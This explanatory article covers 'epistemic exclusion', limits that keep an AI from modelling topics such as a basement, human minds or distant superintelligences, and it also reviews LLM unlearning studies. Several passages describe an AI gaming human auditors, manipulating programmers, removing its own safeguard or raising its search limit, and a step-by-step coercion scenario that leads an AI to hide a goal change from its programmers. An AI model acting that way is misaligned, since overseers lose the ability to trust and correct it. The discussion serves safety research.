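# Epistemic exclusion: keeping topics out of an AI's model of the world

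## The original problem: a basement and the number 333

An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit on an artificial intelligence that keeps it from modelling a particular part of reality, such as the contents of one room, the minds of its users or the biology of dangerous viruses. Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the term in *Epistemic exclusion*, a short page dated 28 December 2015 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project where he described many open problems of this kind. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe.

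Under his definition, the AI does not model the excluded thing, or models it only with a restricted model class, meaning a limited set of hypotheses that leaves out the most accurate ones. If the AI can change itself, it must also not want to model the thing. Yudkowsky added that nobody had investigated how to build such a limit to last. Developers of language models have since begun to delete facts from finished systems and to leave whole subjects out of training data. Most of them were not responding to Yudkowsky, but they have run into several of the difficulties he described.

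### Why limit what an AI knows

The idea comes from a plan for a Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence (a system able to reason about more or less any subject) that carries out a series of bounded orders from people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. An order to paint one car pink can be completed with limited effort. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas a Task AGI needs only enough power for its current task, and its designers can in principle limit it to that. Arbital describes the advantage as only a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

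Knowledge is one of the powers that designers might limit in an AI. The slogan in Arbital's *Limited AGI* is "don't run the search". Suppose the designers worry that an AI will find ways to manipulate its users. They could let it search through all the ways of influencing people and try to guarantee that it rejects the bad ones. Or they could arrange for it never to search there, so that they don't need a filter that works against a system cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky's example of an exclusion, the behaviorist genie, takes the second approach. It is a Task AGI that models human minds only crudely.

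According to the same Arbital page, the main obstacle is that nobody builds a general reasoner with separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer cannot weaken one and leave the other strong. The system uses the same knowledge of engines, metal fatigue and air resistance for both. Damaging its understanding of engines to make it worse at thinking about cars will also make it worse at thinking about planes. Its abilities are easy to limit only where they happen to be separate, and finding those places requires a fairly detailed understanding of how the system works inside.

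### The basement

Yudkowsky's test case is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. This is difficult because most facts bear on many others, so the AI could infer what is in the basement from other things it predicts. The temperature of the pipes running through the room depends on what stands next to them. Vans deliver things that you take down to the basement and never bring back up. You might fetch a coat before going down, or stay there until midnight.

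A small calculation shows how information about the basement leaks out. Suppose half of such houses keep a large freezer in the basement. Houses with a freezer take a bulk delivery of meat in 90% of months and, independently, have a high electricity bill in 90% of months. Houses without one do each of these in only 10% of months. An AI that ignores deliveries gives a high bill a probability of 0.5. An AI that has seen a bulk delivery this month can predict the bill better, because the chance of a freezer is now 0.9 and the chance of a high bill is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

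The van and the electricity meter are outside the basement, so a rule against modelling the basement seems to let the AI study both. Training it to predict bills accurately will then push it towards an internal quantity that tracks the freezer, rising after a delivery of meat and raising the forecast for the bill. Its designers might find this quantity labelled "household type 2" or, more likely, not labelled at all. Yudkowsky expected many naive solutions to end this way, with an AI that builds something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. The designers can try to forbid the substitute too, but then the AI has to stay at 0.5 and predicts something upstairs less accurately than it could.

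Yudkowsky offered this as an intuition. A later theorem gives it partial support, although its authors were not writing about exclusions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives goals of the form "reach this state, then that one", in an environment where every state is reachable from every other. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Now take P, the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Anyone who can query the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can recover P with an error of at most

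√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Its choice between two incompatible sub-goals shows which one is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability. The proof does not depend on how the agent was built or where it stores its knowledge, so deleting a component called "basement model" would not change the conclusion as long as the agent still performed well.

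The theorem leaves gaps that matter for exclusions. Its bound is loose for rare events, which an imperfect agent may never learn. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. And their theorem covers agents that see the whole environment and are competent at goals throughout it, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has no goal inside the basement. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) narrows this last gap somewhat by extending the result to environments the agent sees only in part and requiring a smaller range of goals. An AI could still stay ignorant of a basement that none of its tasks touch, but that looks much harder if its tasks include laying pipe next door.

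Experiments on language models offer a more direct parallel. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites 2024 experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in which models worked out the value of a hidden variable from implicit evidence scattered across their training data. An AI would do roughly the same with the meat deliveries and the electricity bills.

### The number 333

The second example does away with the physical world. How would one build a really good mathematician who never knew or cared whether 333 is prime? (It is not: 333 = 9 × 37.)

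The digits of 333 sum to 9, so casting out nines shows immediately that it is a multiple of 9. The mathematician would have to skip this check whenever she saw 333 in decimal notation. But she can't drop the rule for one number alone, because it follows from place value. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder. A proof of this for every whole number also covers 333. To stay ignorant, she must lose either the proof or the ability to apply a general theorem to a particular case.

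Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if somebody gave her the problem 3 × (100 + 10 + 1). The answer is 300 + 30 + 3 = 333, and the problem is already written with 3 as a factor. She could refuse to answer or get it wrong, but then she could no longer multiply reliably. She could also answer correctly and fail to notice that a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime, but that would mean giving up the definition of a prime.

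A mathematician who does not know whether 333 is prime also cannot know the position of any later prime. The 67th prime is 331 and the 68th is 337, but for her 337 might be the 68th or the 69th. Nor can she say how many primes there are below 1,000, because the answer is 168 if 333 is composite and would be 169 if it were prime.

Stopping her from looking for factors wouldn't help either. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is an odd prime, then 2 raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 333 the remainder is 256, so she could tell that 333 is not prime without finding a factor.

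A closed basement may leak only a little evidence about what is inside, and that evidence is only probabilistic. The arithmetic case is stricter because the excluded fact follows with certainty from things the mathematician needs for other purposes. Language model researchers have since described this kind of leakage formally.

### Why an agent would want to know

So far the AI has picked up forbidden knowledge as a by-product of being good at other things. The second half of the definition concerns an AI that goes looking for it, and a result from decision theory applies here. The British statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces its forerunners, including a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished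 note by Frank Ramsey.

Suppose an AI has to route a pipe. A safe route always gives a reward of 0.6. A shorter route under the basement gives a reward of 1 if the basement is empty and 0 if it is not, and the AI assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5.

| Plan | Basement empty | Basement not empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Route under the basement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
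| Look, then choose | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best choice is worth 0.6 without looking and 0.8 with a free look, so the look is worth 0.2. Good's proof generalises the last row. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each possible result instead of one act for all of them. It could also ignore the result and act as it would have without looking, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better unless some single act is best whatever the observation shows.

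The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Looking must be free, which Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* means that it takes no money or time and forfeits no other opportunity. Skyrms makes two more conditions explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change the thing being examined, as striking a match to find out whether it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on what it sees and then choose the best act.

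A designer could try to build an exclusion by breaking one of these conditions. Making the AI update badly on evidence about the basement is unattractive, because it uses the same rules of inference for everything else. The obvious alternative is to penalize looking. In the example a penalty of just over 0.2 is enough, but the right figure depends on the task, and if the rewards were ten times larger, looking would be worth 2. A penalty for looking also leaves indirect evidence unpenalized. Suppose the AI can tap on the outside wall, and nine times in ten the sound correctly indicates whether the room is empty. After a hollow sound the basement route is worth 0.9, and after a dull one the AI takes the safe route for 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the AI gets three quarters of the value of looking without opening the basement door.

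A rational agent should sometimes turn down free information. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, which an observer can read only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer thinks an even number likelier, buys a 60-cent bet that pays a dollar on "even", and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the observer bets on "odd" and loses too. Anyone who knows this in advance should not look. But the case depends on an observer who cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance has provided, and some philosophers deny that this is possible. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is a sign of. An ordinary look into a basement falls under neither exception, so neither is much use to a designer.

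Good's reasoning also applies to an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes how Wayne Myrvold and Alejandro Pérez Carballo extended it to agents that value only accuracy. Such an agent can compare possible investigations by how accurate it expects to be after each. By that measure, finding out more about the basement never looks worse than finding out less.

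An exclusion may not last if the AI can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or change its own code, in ways that keep its thinking the same in that respect. An agent that wants nothing but paperclips is stable in its goal, because it would only build other paperclip maximisers. An agent that accepts any plan that is good enough is not stable in that respect, because building a successor that maximises may be good enough. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives an example closer to an exclusion. A programmer limits a search inside an AI to exactly 100 rounds, and the proof that the search is safe depends on that number. More rounds give better results, so an AI that can edit its code has a reason to raise the limit.

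A block on the basement camera is in the same position as the 100 rounds. The AI loses 0.2 every time a pipe job comes up, so removing the block is an improvement by its own standards. Putting the exclusion into the goals should hold up better, because an agent judges changes to itself by its current goals, and one that really disvalued knowing about the basement would have no reason to stop disvaluing it. But somebody then has to define what counts as knowing. "Household type 2" would have to count, and so would the sound of the wall. Such an exclusion can be no more secure than its definition of a stand-in, and that was the original difficulty with the basement.

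### Good enough, and a list of permitted subjects

Yudkowsky left open the possibility that exclusions could work. In practice, people want an exclusion for a reason, such as stopping an AI from modelling humans in too much detail or from thinking about distant superintelligences, and that reason determines how much ignorance is enough. They may not need the AI to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded topic. An owner who keeps private letters in the basement loses nothing if the AI infers that there is a freezer there, and the AI can be less accurate about electricity bills if necessary. The examples are hard largely because their standard is absolute, so relaxing it helps a lot. It helps less with 333, because nobody has a reason for excluding the number that would determine how much ignorance is enough.

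In June 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, where he announced a list of principles for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The list is part of a novel he was co-writing online. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes the premise as a world that has plans to create a limited AI in an emergency, with as many safeguards as it has thought of by then. Under one principle, "domaining", the AI should work out only what it needs to know for its task, rather than everything outside an excluded topic. Ideally it should also think about separate subjects separately, so that it does not reason about its operators while it designs a machine part. Under a companion principle, any boundary inside the system should be defined by what is allowed, not by what is forbidden.

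A list of permitted subjects excludes anything the designers forget, so they don't have to foresee every danger and every stand-in for it, as they would with a list of forbidden subjects. The pipe-laying AI might be allowed soil, pipe diameters and the street plan. If its designers leave out something harmless, such as the local frost depth, it does its job worse, and they find out and add it.

Under domaining, permitted subjects can still carry evidence about the forbidden one. Damp soil beside a wall and a warm pipe inside it both bear on what is in the basement, and both belong on any sensible list for laying pipe. The task may also need the forbidden fact itself. If the short route runs under the basement floor, a rule of "only what the task needs" permits thinking about the basement. Similarly, any list that permits the mathematician to use multiplication also lets in 333. The instruction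 to keep subjects apart also assumes that the system divides its knowledge by subject, but Arbital's page on limited AI had said that a general reasoner does not.

The four-sentence entry on domaining doesn't describe a mechanism. In a comment under *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for building a corrigible system or even for thinking about one. He wanted to hear which features of a system's training or operation would make it corrigible. The objection seems fair for domaining, because a designer who accepts the principle still has to find a way to train an AI that learns only about soil and pipes.

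## Excluding minds: people and distant superintelligences

People are harder to leave out of an AI's model of the world than a basement is, because they affect almost everything the AI will work on. Yudkowsky still thought them one of the better candidates for exclusion. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes his proposal for an AI that would understand materials and machines in full depth but model minds only through an approved list of simple models. "Behaviorist" alludes to the followers of B. F. Skinner, psychologists who studied behavior and thought it disreputable to talk about what goes on in people's heads. Such an AI could predict that a driver will stop at a red light without representing the driver's beliefs. The 2022 list of corrigibility principles includes the same idea under the name "behaviorism".

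Yudkowsky hoped to avoid several harms by keeping an AI from modeling minds in depth. One is mindcrime, harm to a morally relevant being that exists only as a simulation inside an AI. To predict a frightened person very accurately, an AI might run a simulation so detailed that the simulation itself is frightened, and it might start and delete millions of these while comparing plans. Another harm is manipulation, since an AI that can predict how its programmers will react to a sentence can search for the sentence that gets its plan approved. The restriction should also make self-improvement somewhat harder, because an AI that cannot think deeply about minds cannot think deeply about its own. Such an AI could still do important things with technology.

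### Two designs and their cost

In Yudkowsky's first design, the AI, which may be able to rewrite itself, watches for prediction problems that are about to become problems about minds and sends them to the permitted models. This requires a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test may reject some harmless computations, but it must never pass a person, and it must pass enough computations for the AI to work with. The test also has to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and every subprogram the AI might write. Nobody has such a test, and building one seems to require a good part of a theory of consciousness.

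The test deals only with mindcrime. To prevent manipulation, the AI must also recognise whenever it is modelling a human, and Yudkowsky counted modelling anything that humans partly affect as modelling humans. A program that forecasts the load on a bridge, for example, will learn that the load peaks at half past eight and at five and is very light on Christmas morning. The program's representation of this pattern is a small model of commuters, much as "household type 2" was a small model of the freezer. This model is harmless, but the program would forecast better if it learned why commuters travel, and the restriction to permitted models might prevent that.

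The second design is a known-algorithm, non-self-improving AI. Its programmers know how it works and which models it uses, and people approve each new subject before the AI starts on it. They could keep it away from programmer psychology by never approving that subject. Yudkowsky thought this might be good enough, provided that no model of people developed within an approved subject. He also worried about the workload if the AI asked for a new human-modelling domain every second. Reviewing 86,400 requests a day, at a minute each, would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

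Either design makes the AI worse at understanding orders. A person told to paint a car pink leaves the windows and headlights alone, because she knows what owners want from cars. An AI with a crude model of owners needs explicit instructions not to paint them. Yudkowsky called the restriction very severe because it rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what its users value.

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano wrote that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much performance for safety, unless a very well-coordinated group was in charge and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with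 it and will cause trouble one way or another.

His first argument has held up well. The leading language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them on human judgements of their answers. His second argument is harder to settle, because it depends on whether one expects the first powerful AI to contain serious mistakes.

### An auditor the AI knows nothing about

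Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did expect mistakes. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged researchers to put more work into AI systems without human models. A human model is any part of an AI that predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. The paper's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. When its developers test it on invented cities, its plans look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends on whether it knows what looks sensible to people.

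Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's plans are good and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the auditors, its bad plans have no particular tendency to look good, and perhaps 10% of them get through. An approved plan is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the AI has learned what auditors like and 80% of its bad plans get through, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, which is barely higher than the 0.5 for a plan nobody has audited. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if she studied past papers instead of the subject itself.

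The AI's ignorance doesn't remove the problem, because developers who reject a plan will repair the AI and try again. If reviewers mistakenly approve 10% of bad plans, a team whose plans are all bad has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved in ten independent attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant regarded this selection pressure as weaker than pressure from the AI's own search, because it acts once per attempt rather than continually.

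Their argument about bugs amounts to a reply to Christiano. Developers who know exactly how to build a safe AI may still make a coding error, so they should want designs close to the intended one to be safe too. Reversing a sign in the objective of a puzzle-solving AI makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in an AI that has learned what people value might make it pursue whatever they most want to avoid. Even a correct model of human values carries a risk, because a third party could extract concessions from the AI by threatening the things people care about. An exclusion could limit the damage from a bug, though Christiano was right that it would not fix the bug.

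Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that human models are hard to avoid, because tasks reveal information about the people who set them. The problem of designing a transit system, for example, includes facts about where passengers live and how far they will walk, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Without a human model, an AI also needs a complete specification of its task, and people usually leave out things they care about. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may work best. They concluded that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well or not at all.

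Rohin Shah of DeepMind disagreed with much of this, and he and Garrabrant discussed it in February 2021. Shah argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback. In his view, an AI trained on physics problems learns little about people even if people mark its answers, whereas one trained for sales learns a lot about them however it is trained. Garrabrant replied that a mark for a correct answer can carry almost no information about people, but that overseers often also comment on the AI's reasoning, and those comments convey how they think. Shah agreed, and guessed that such comments might increase the human information tenfold for physics, a figure he said he had made up, but would hardly matter for sales.

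This leaves designers with a difficult choice, because commenting on an AI's reasoning can also catch one that reaches right answers by bad means. Shah wanted to keep the oversight and thought doing so was over a hundred times more likely to work. He also expected ignorance to stop protecting people from a far more capable AI, which might want resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. Garrabrant didn't think his own approach was likely to succeed either, but he was pessimistic about the alternatives. He hoped overseers could learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, which seemed to him much easier than telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

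### How much a persuader needs to know

Systems trained on human text have since become better than skilled people at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with laypeople, professional canvassers and championship debaters. The AI systems moved opinions about 6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

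It is less clear that a detailed model of the listener explains this. In three earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some models information about the person they were talking to, such as the person's existing opinion and reasons for it. This increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, while telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased it by 2.3. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

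An AI that persuades people by citing many facts about bridges needs to know a lot about them, as a behaviorist genie would. Preventing the genie from modeling individual programmers in detail may therefore protect those programmers less than Yudkowsky hoped. But all the AIs in these experiments had learned from human text how people in general argue and respond, so the results don't show how well an AI without that background would persuade people.

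The results do support Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. How strongly listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. The listeners were survey participants, not trained auditors. Most of the effect on their opinions had also disappeared when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, but even a temporary effect could be enough for an auditor to approve a bad plan.

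### Minds that nobody has seen

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky also recommended that the first advanced AI not think about alien civilizations at all, since some might contain superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. He feared that the AI might predict a hostile superintelligence in such detail that it was in effect running it, and that the simulated mind would then break out. The AI might also commit mindcrime against the inhabitants of an alien world it simulated, or become convinced that it was itself living in an alien's simulation. It might give in to blackmail from an imagined paperclip maximiser that demanded it adopt the goal of making paperclips and hide the change from its programmers.

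The last fear needs some explanation. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes roughly the following steps:

1. Designers give an AI a goal that refers to the causes of its experiences, such as doing what the people typing at its keyboard really want.
2. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of the AI, all with the same experiences as the original.
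3. The AI cannot tell which one it is. If there are 999,999 copies and it considers itself equally likely to be any of them or the original, it gives itself one chance in a million of being the original.
4. The most probable cause of the typing is now the superintelligence, which can make the simulated typists want anything it likes.
5. The original AI acts on those wishes in the real world.

The AI does the damage by predicting what the superintelligence would do, so no signal has to cross space. The prediction is plausible if the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were also settling what any accurate model of it will predict. If the superintelligence chooses to run the copies, an AI that models it well will expect them. Running them takes few resources compared with what the superintelligence could gain, which is control over everything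 the original AI could ever reach. The best outcome for the superintelligence would be for the AI to believe in copies that the superintelligence never runs.

The attack works only if the AI reasons about the causes of its experiences in this way, expects distant superintelligences to use such a decision theory and to care what happens here, and has goals that change with its beliefs about its surroundings. Excluding distant superintelligences from the AI's model removes the second condition. Designers could instead address the third by tying part of the AI's goals directly to a sensor, such as a switch the programmers can press. A belief about who is behind the keyboard would then not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

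One commenter on the page argued that an AI that keeps wrongly expecting to find itself in a simulation should learn after a hundred failures that it isn't in one. The reply was that the belief may not be an error. If a superintelligence runs a million faithful copies, each sees the same ordinary days as the original, so those days aren't evidence either way. The commenter's better point was that an AI need not assume it is equally likely to be each copy, and that assuming so is itself a failure of learning.

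Yudkowsky expected distant superintelligences to be easier to exclude than most topics. No known task requires a Task AGI to think about them, and nobody has seen any aliens, so removing them should leave the rest of the AI's model intact and no observations unexplained.

The empty sky is itself evidence about aliens, though. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no aliens in a universe large and old enough to have produced many, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that an advanced AI would naturally consider them when it tried to explain this. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues also treat the date of humanity's arrival as evidence. Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early, since many stars will shine for trillions of years. They explain this by supposing that some civilizations expand fast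 and will fill the universe, leaving no room for latecomers. They say people see no such civilizations because these would arrive soon after their light, a point the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in the title of a post, *Once we can see them, it’s too late*. Moore (2022), in a review of the paper, called it a significant advance on the paradox.

An astronomer AI would therefore have some use for a model of aliens. But Hanson's model describes civilizations with just three numbers: how often they appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises over time. An AI could use these numbers without working out what any alien wants, whereas Yudkowsky's fears concern detailed models of alien minds. A restricted model class would lose very little here, and an AI that lays pipe or designs bridges doesn't need even these numbers.

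An AI is more likely to get the forbidden idea from human writing. Christiano thought it would be futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, and some people have published such scenarios. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a new AI reasons that an older superintelligence must exist somewhere and plans to negotiate a conditional surrender. Any AI that learns from the web may read this story unless its developers filter it out.

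Christiano was also unworried that a simulated superintelligence might break out. He thought this mattered only if human AI research was so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens would produce a powerful AI sooner. He added that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, and would have to judge its own robustness correctly in any case. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI that could do far more than it wants to, while a hostile mind inside it, though smaller, would use all its abilities. This is a good answer for an AI limited by its preferences, but a weaker one for an AI that lacks the ability to model such a mind. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI without that ability was in correspondingly less danger.

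### Whether the AI would keep the block

The LessWrong user Lorec argued in September 2024 that such an exclusion would not last. In *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, an AI that wants to serve its human creators reads a Vernor Vinge story about a mysterious figure whose messages may come from beyond Earth. It realises it must check whether its own creators are really human. It notices that its thoughts stop whenever it turns to distant superintelligences. The block looks like a well-meant precaution, but aliens posing as its creators might have installed the same one. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

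The argument has a gap. The AI must think about aliens to suspect them, and a working exclusion would prevent that thought, so the block in Lorec's scenario must be incomplete. Like the cap of 100 search rounds, the block also isn't reflectively stable, because the AI's goals give it a reason to investigate and no reason to stay ignorant. The scenario does show that good goals can make matters worse, since this AI removes its protection out of loyalty to humans. Lorec would prefer to make the AI resistant to manipulation by distant minds, but admits to having "no idea how to do this".

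An AI that is open to blackmail might have its own reason to keep the block. Suppose its task is worth 1 if nobody threatens it, 0.4 if it gives in to a threat, and 0 if it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat. Once the AI has modelled the threat, giving in is the better choice, and a blackmailer who foresees this has a reason to threaten it. If the AI cannot model the blackmailer, a threat has no influence on it, so making one is pointless and the AI keeps the full 1, which is 0.6 more than it would get by giving in. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply here, because deciding to model the blackmailer brings on the threat.

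The AI could reach this conclusion from a general rule about threats, without modelling any particular alien. But an AI that reliably refuses to give in to threats would also keep the full 1, since nobody gains by threatening it, and it could still think about any topic, so ignorance helps only an agent that would give in.

The exclusion of people has no similar protection. Programmers can influence the AI whether or not it models them, and modeling what they want would help it do almost every task better.

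## Removing one fact from a language model

Developers sometimes need a language model to forget something it has already learned, such as a private person's details or a passage from a copyrighted book. Retraining the model without that material is usually too expensive, so they use unlearning, which alters the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answer. The aim, close to Yudkowsky's, is a model that lacks one fact and keeps everything else. Most unlearning methods target only that fact, so the model may be able to deduce it from related facts it still has, much as the mathematician can deduce that 333 is not prime.

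### Facts that follow from other facts

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the problem. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. The deductive closure of K under R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and every fact the rules can deduce from facts in the set. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts U has deeply unlearned the fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R), the closure of the remaining facts.

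Suppose a model knows four facts about a family:

- Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.

If A is B's mother, then B is A's child. If a woman's husband has a child, that child is also hers (this rule ignores stepchildren). The developers want to remove the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt. Deleting only that fact achieves little, because it follows from the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila. If they delete both, the first still follows from the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Xavier's child is Wyatt, so they also have to delete one of those.

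The result is a minimal removal set, meaning that the target cannot be deduced when the whole set is removed but can be deduced again if any member is restored. This example has two such sets of three facts each, because removing either fact about Xavier is enough. Wu and colleagues score a method against whichever minimal set it comes closest to removing. Recall is the share of that set the method has removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that remain in the model. A method that removes only the first two facts on the list has a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes all four has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because it also removes the one fact it could have kept.

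At a recall of 2/3, the identity of Camila's child can still be deduced with certainty from the remaining facts, and the same is true at any recall below 1.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about their family relations, 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, the largest of which, Llama3-8b, was small even then. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, so that the right answer becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization also makes the right answer less likely, but limits how far the model can drift from the original. The other two methods first overtrain a copy of the model on the fact. The task-vector method then subtracts the resulting change from the model's parameters, while "Who's Harry Potter"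 lowers the probability of the words that the copy tends to produce.

Gradient ascent could remove only the target fact with little other damage. Deep unlearning was much harder, because a single family fact could require removing more than ten facts. When recall was at least 0.8, the best average accuracy on the facts that should have been kept was 0.77. When accuracy was at least 0.8, the best recall was 0.75. The damage was mainly to facts similar to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent at a recall of at least 0.8 kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations.

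The larger models generally did better. Wu and colleagues suggested this might be because they represent the connections between facts better, so that related facts disappear together. If so, entanglement would make it easier to remove a whole cluster of facts but harder to remove only one.

### Cutting the supporting paths

The methods in that experiment knew nothing about which other facts supported the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the supporting facts first and then choose which of them to remove. Their example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The method has three stages:

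1. **Search.** Starting from Ron, it asks the model for related people and things, then asks about each of those, and continues until it reaches Ginny. A model's answer leaves out much of what it associates with Ron, so the method also reads further names out of the model's intermediate layers.
2. **Select.** A language model checks whether the facts along each path really imply the target. The method then keeps only facts that the original model answers correctly and with enough confidence.
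3. **Sever.** It gives each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem in the mathematics of networks. The developers then apply an ordinary unlearning method to the cut and the target together.

In an example with invented confidences, one path runs from Ron to his father Arthur (0.95) and from Arthur to his daughter Ginny (0.9). Another runs from Ron to his brother Bill (0.8), from Bill to Arthur (0.8), and from Arthur to Ginny. Removing Ron's links to Arthur and Bill would break both paths, but those links have a total confidence of 1.75. Both paths also use the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father, so removing that one link, with a confidence of 0.9, is enough to break them.

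Wang and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths among the facts from the novels that the model answered correctly. The table gives their results with negative preference optimization. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional drop in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The next column gives the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change, and the last gives accuracy on a standard set of reasoning problems.

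| Model and facts removed | Paths broken | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gemma, none | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
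| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cut broke more paths than removing the targets alone did, with all five unlearning methods and on both models, and general knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points. In the last row, Gemma has a perfect path score because it lost the ability to answer, so the path score needs to be read alongside the other columns.

Part of the improvement comes from training on more examples, since the cut adds about 130 facts to the 100 targets. When Wang and colleagues gave the targets-only version of Qwen the same number of examples, the cut still broke more paths, but its advantage was only 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five methods. The cut also changed more of the nearby facts every time. Forgetting became less effective with more targets, too. The average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

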